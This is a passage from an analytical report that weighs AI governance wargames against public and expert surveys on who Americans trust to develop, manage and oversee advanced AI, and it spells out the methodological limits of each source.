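Games can't establish the probability of real outcomes. Suppose all six groups in Two Moonshots had decided to support the American company. If groups like these did so only 70% of the time, all six would still do so about 12% of the time. Even a thousand runs would measure only how such players respond to that particular script. In RAND's scenario, the company always asks for help, but a real company with a large lead might tell the government nothing.

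Simulation games also need someone to play the rival. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game about cyberattacks in which members of Congress played the US government and an AI agent played the Chinese government. The agent had been trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. That is a sensible basis for imitating China's past behaviour, but it includes no example of how China would use a decisive AI lead, because China has never had one.

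Players can recommend a pause without having to explain it to investors, or sabotage without facing retaliation. This could make them either more generous or more reckless than real leaders, and the games can't show which.

### Whom Americans trusted in 2018

In 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, Zhang and Dafoe carried out one of the first large surveys on who should build AI, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They interviewed 2,387 Americans and matched them to a sample of 2,000 that reflected the country's make-up, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019).

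In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe report that half of respondents had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, and 49% had that much confidence in the US military. Technology companies came slightly lower. Across the questions about developing and managing AI, scientific organisations ranked just behind universities and the military, followed by technology companies other than Facebook and then intelligence agencies. The federal government, state governments and the United Nations ranked lower still, and Facebook came last.

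These differences are less precise than the sample size suggests. Each person rated only five of 15 developers, chosen at random, so each developer received about 670 ratings. That gives a figure near 50% a margin of error of almost four percentage points, so the one-point gap between universities and the military could easily be due to chance. The survey also explained what CERN, NATO and OpenAI were, so respondents may have been rating a short description more than an organisation they knew.

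Trust in the state also depended on the question's wording. Americans trusted the military as much as any other group to *develop* AI. But when Zhang and Dafoe asked whom they trusted to *manage* AI in the public's interest, respondents had more confidence in technology companies and non-governmental organisations than in the government. A national AI project might therefore have been more popular if the military ran it than if a civilian department did.

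In a 2019 survey, 524 AI researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered similar questions. They trusted international bodies such as the UN and the EU much more than the American public did, and had relatively little trust in the armed forces of the countries where they worked. Their knowledge of AI may explain some of the difference, but it doesn't make them experts on armies or the UN.

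### Newer polls on who should be in charge

Four newer surveys come closest to asking who should control advanced AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette polled another 2,000 that autumn on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Fox News asked American voters about oversight. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment in seven countries with varied political systems and economies.

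| Survey | What it asked | Most popular answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | Whom people would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI | "None of the above", then multinational and public-private partnerships |
| Bryson Gillette | "Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI" | International scientific organisations, then national regulators, then independent scientific organisations |
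| Fox News | Who should oversee AI | Technology industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Which approach to regulating AI people prefer | Public over private, international over national |

Only Sargent and colleagues asked about running the AI. The other questions are about making decisions or rules for it, and a respondent could easily want an international body to regulate AI that private companies own.

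The technology industry came first in the Fox News poll only because government was split across several answers. Another 11% of voters chose the president, so 61% in total wanted some part of government to oversee AI, more than twice as many as chose the industry. International bodies were not among the reported answers. A June 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, reported in *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), found more concern about large technology companies than about big government.

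In Bryson Gillette's poll, technology companies ranked fourth overall but first among people who knew least about what AI can already do. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that international scientific organisations were only just ahead of government agencies. International and independent scientific organisations together had the support of about half of adults.

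Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean distrust of every owner listed. More than half of the respondents who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships. This is a little surprising, since 72% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share were similarly worried about Chinese leadership.

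Fear of China affected which owner people chose. Among people with the same backgrounds and other answers, the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" were about twice as high for those who rated that fear at 10 as for those who rated it at 5. The odds of choosing private firms also rose with fear of China, but the odds of choosing a multinational partnership did not clearly change. People who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership.

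Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policy packages with randomly varied features, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Their experiment is the best evidence here that the preference for international rules extends beyond the United States. But it doesn't test whether people would accept what a coalition might require, such as letting foreign governments block their country's use of an AI it had paid for.

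### Limits on companies and a share of the gains

Other polls from 2026 show more agreement about restraint than about ownership. In October, a few months after the AI company employees' open letter, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of American adults held that view. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. But people can want the state to control AI while distrusting whoever currently runs it, and 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. Few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

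Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 82% of likely voters said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show it can be controlled. However, the institute campaigns on AI policy, and few people would disagree with a question worded that way. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) gives more direct evidence, reporting that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all. None of these results implies that respondents would prefer the Pentagon to build it.

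*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes support for making AI companies give half their stock to a public wealth fund. A half stake is nearly twice the 26% of OpenAI that its foundation received. If the shares carried votes, the fund would give the public a large say in how the companies were run, as well as any dividends.

In the Bryson Gillette poll, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among people who work in AI. But 52% of this group supported unrestricted development, so some of them must have supported both opposing approaches.

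### Where the games and surveys differ

Fear of China was associated with greater support for the US government and private firms holding advanced AI in RAND's survey, and with support for faster American development in its game. Neither result proves that fear caused these preferences, but both fit the race models, in which enmity makes restraint harder.

The survey and game results differ most on coalitions. The public tends to favour international arrangements, but agreements in Intelligence Rising were fragile, and the European officials found negotiations too slow. Poll respondents can choose a partnership without working out who pays, who votes or what happens when a member cheats, while players have to deal with at least some of those problems.

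Experts also expect something quite different from what the public wants. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, 75% of respondents expected non-state organisations to gain leverage over governments. Almost 70% thought frontier AI companies would be the most powerful of these by 2035.

### Why trust doesn't predict conduct

People often judge how well an organisation would do something unfamiliar by its reputation for something else. The Americans who trusted the military to develop AI in 2018 had seen little of its AI work and may have been thinking of its soldiers. A multinational partnership has an even greater advantage in a poll, because no such partnership has run a frontier model and the public has no poor record to hold against it.

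Secrecy can also protect an owner's undeserved reputation. A poll in 1960, for example, would have recorded the confidence of people who didn't know about the deliberate release of radiation at Hanford. An owner that concealed its AI accidents could score better in a poll than one that reported them.

Public opinion can still affect what an owner does, because voters can demand inspections or elect people who will take a company's shares. But an owner may behave worse if voters trust it and see no need to inspect it.
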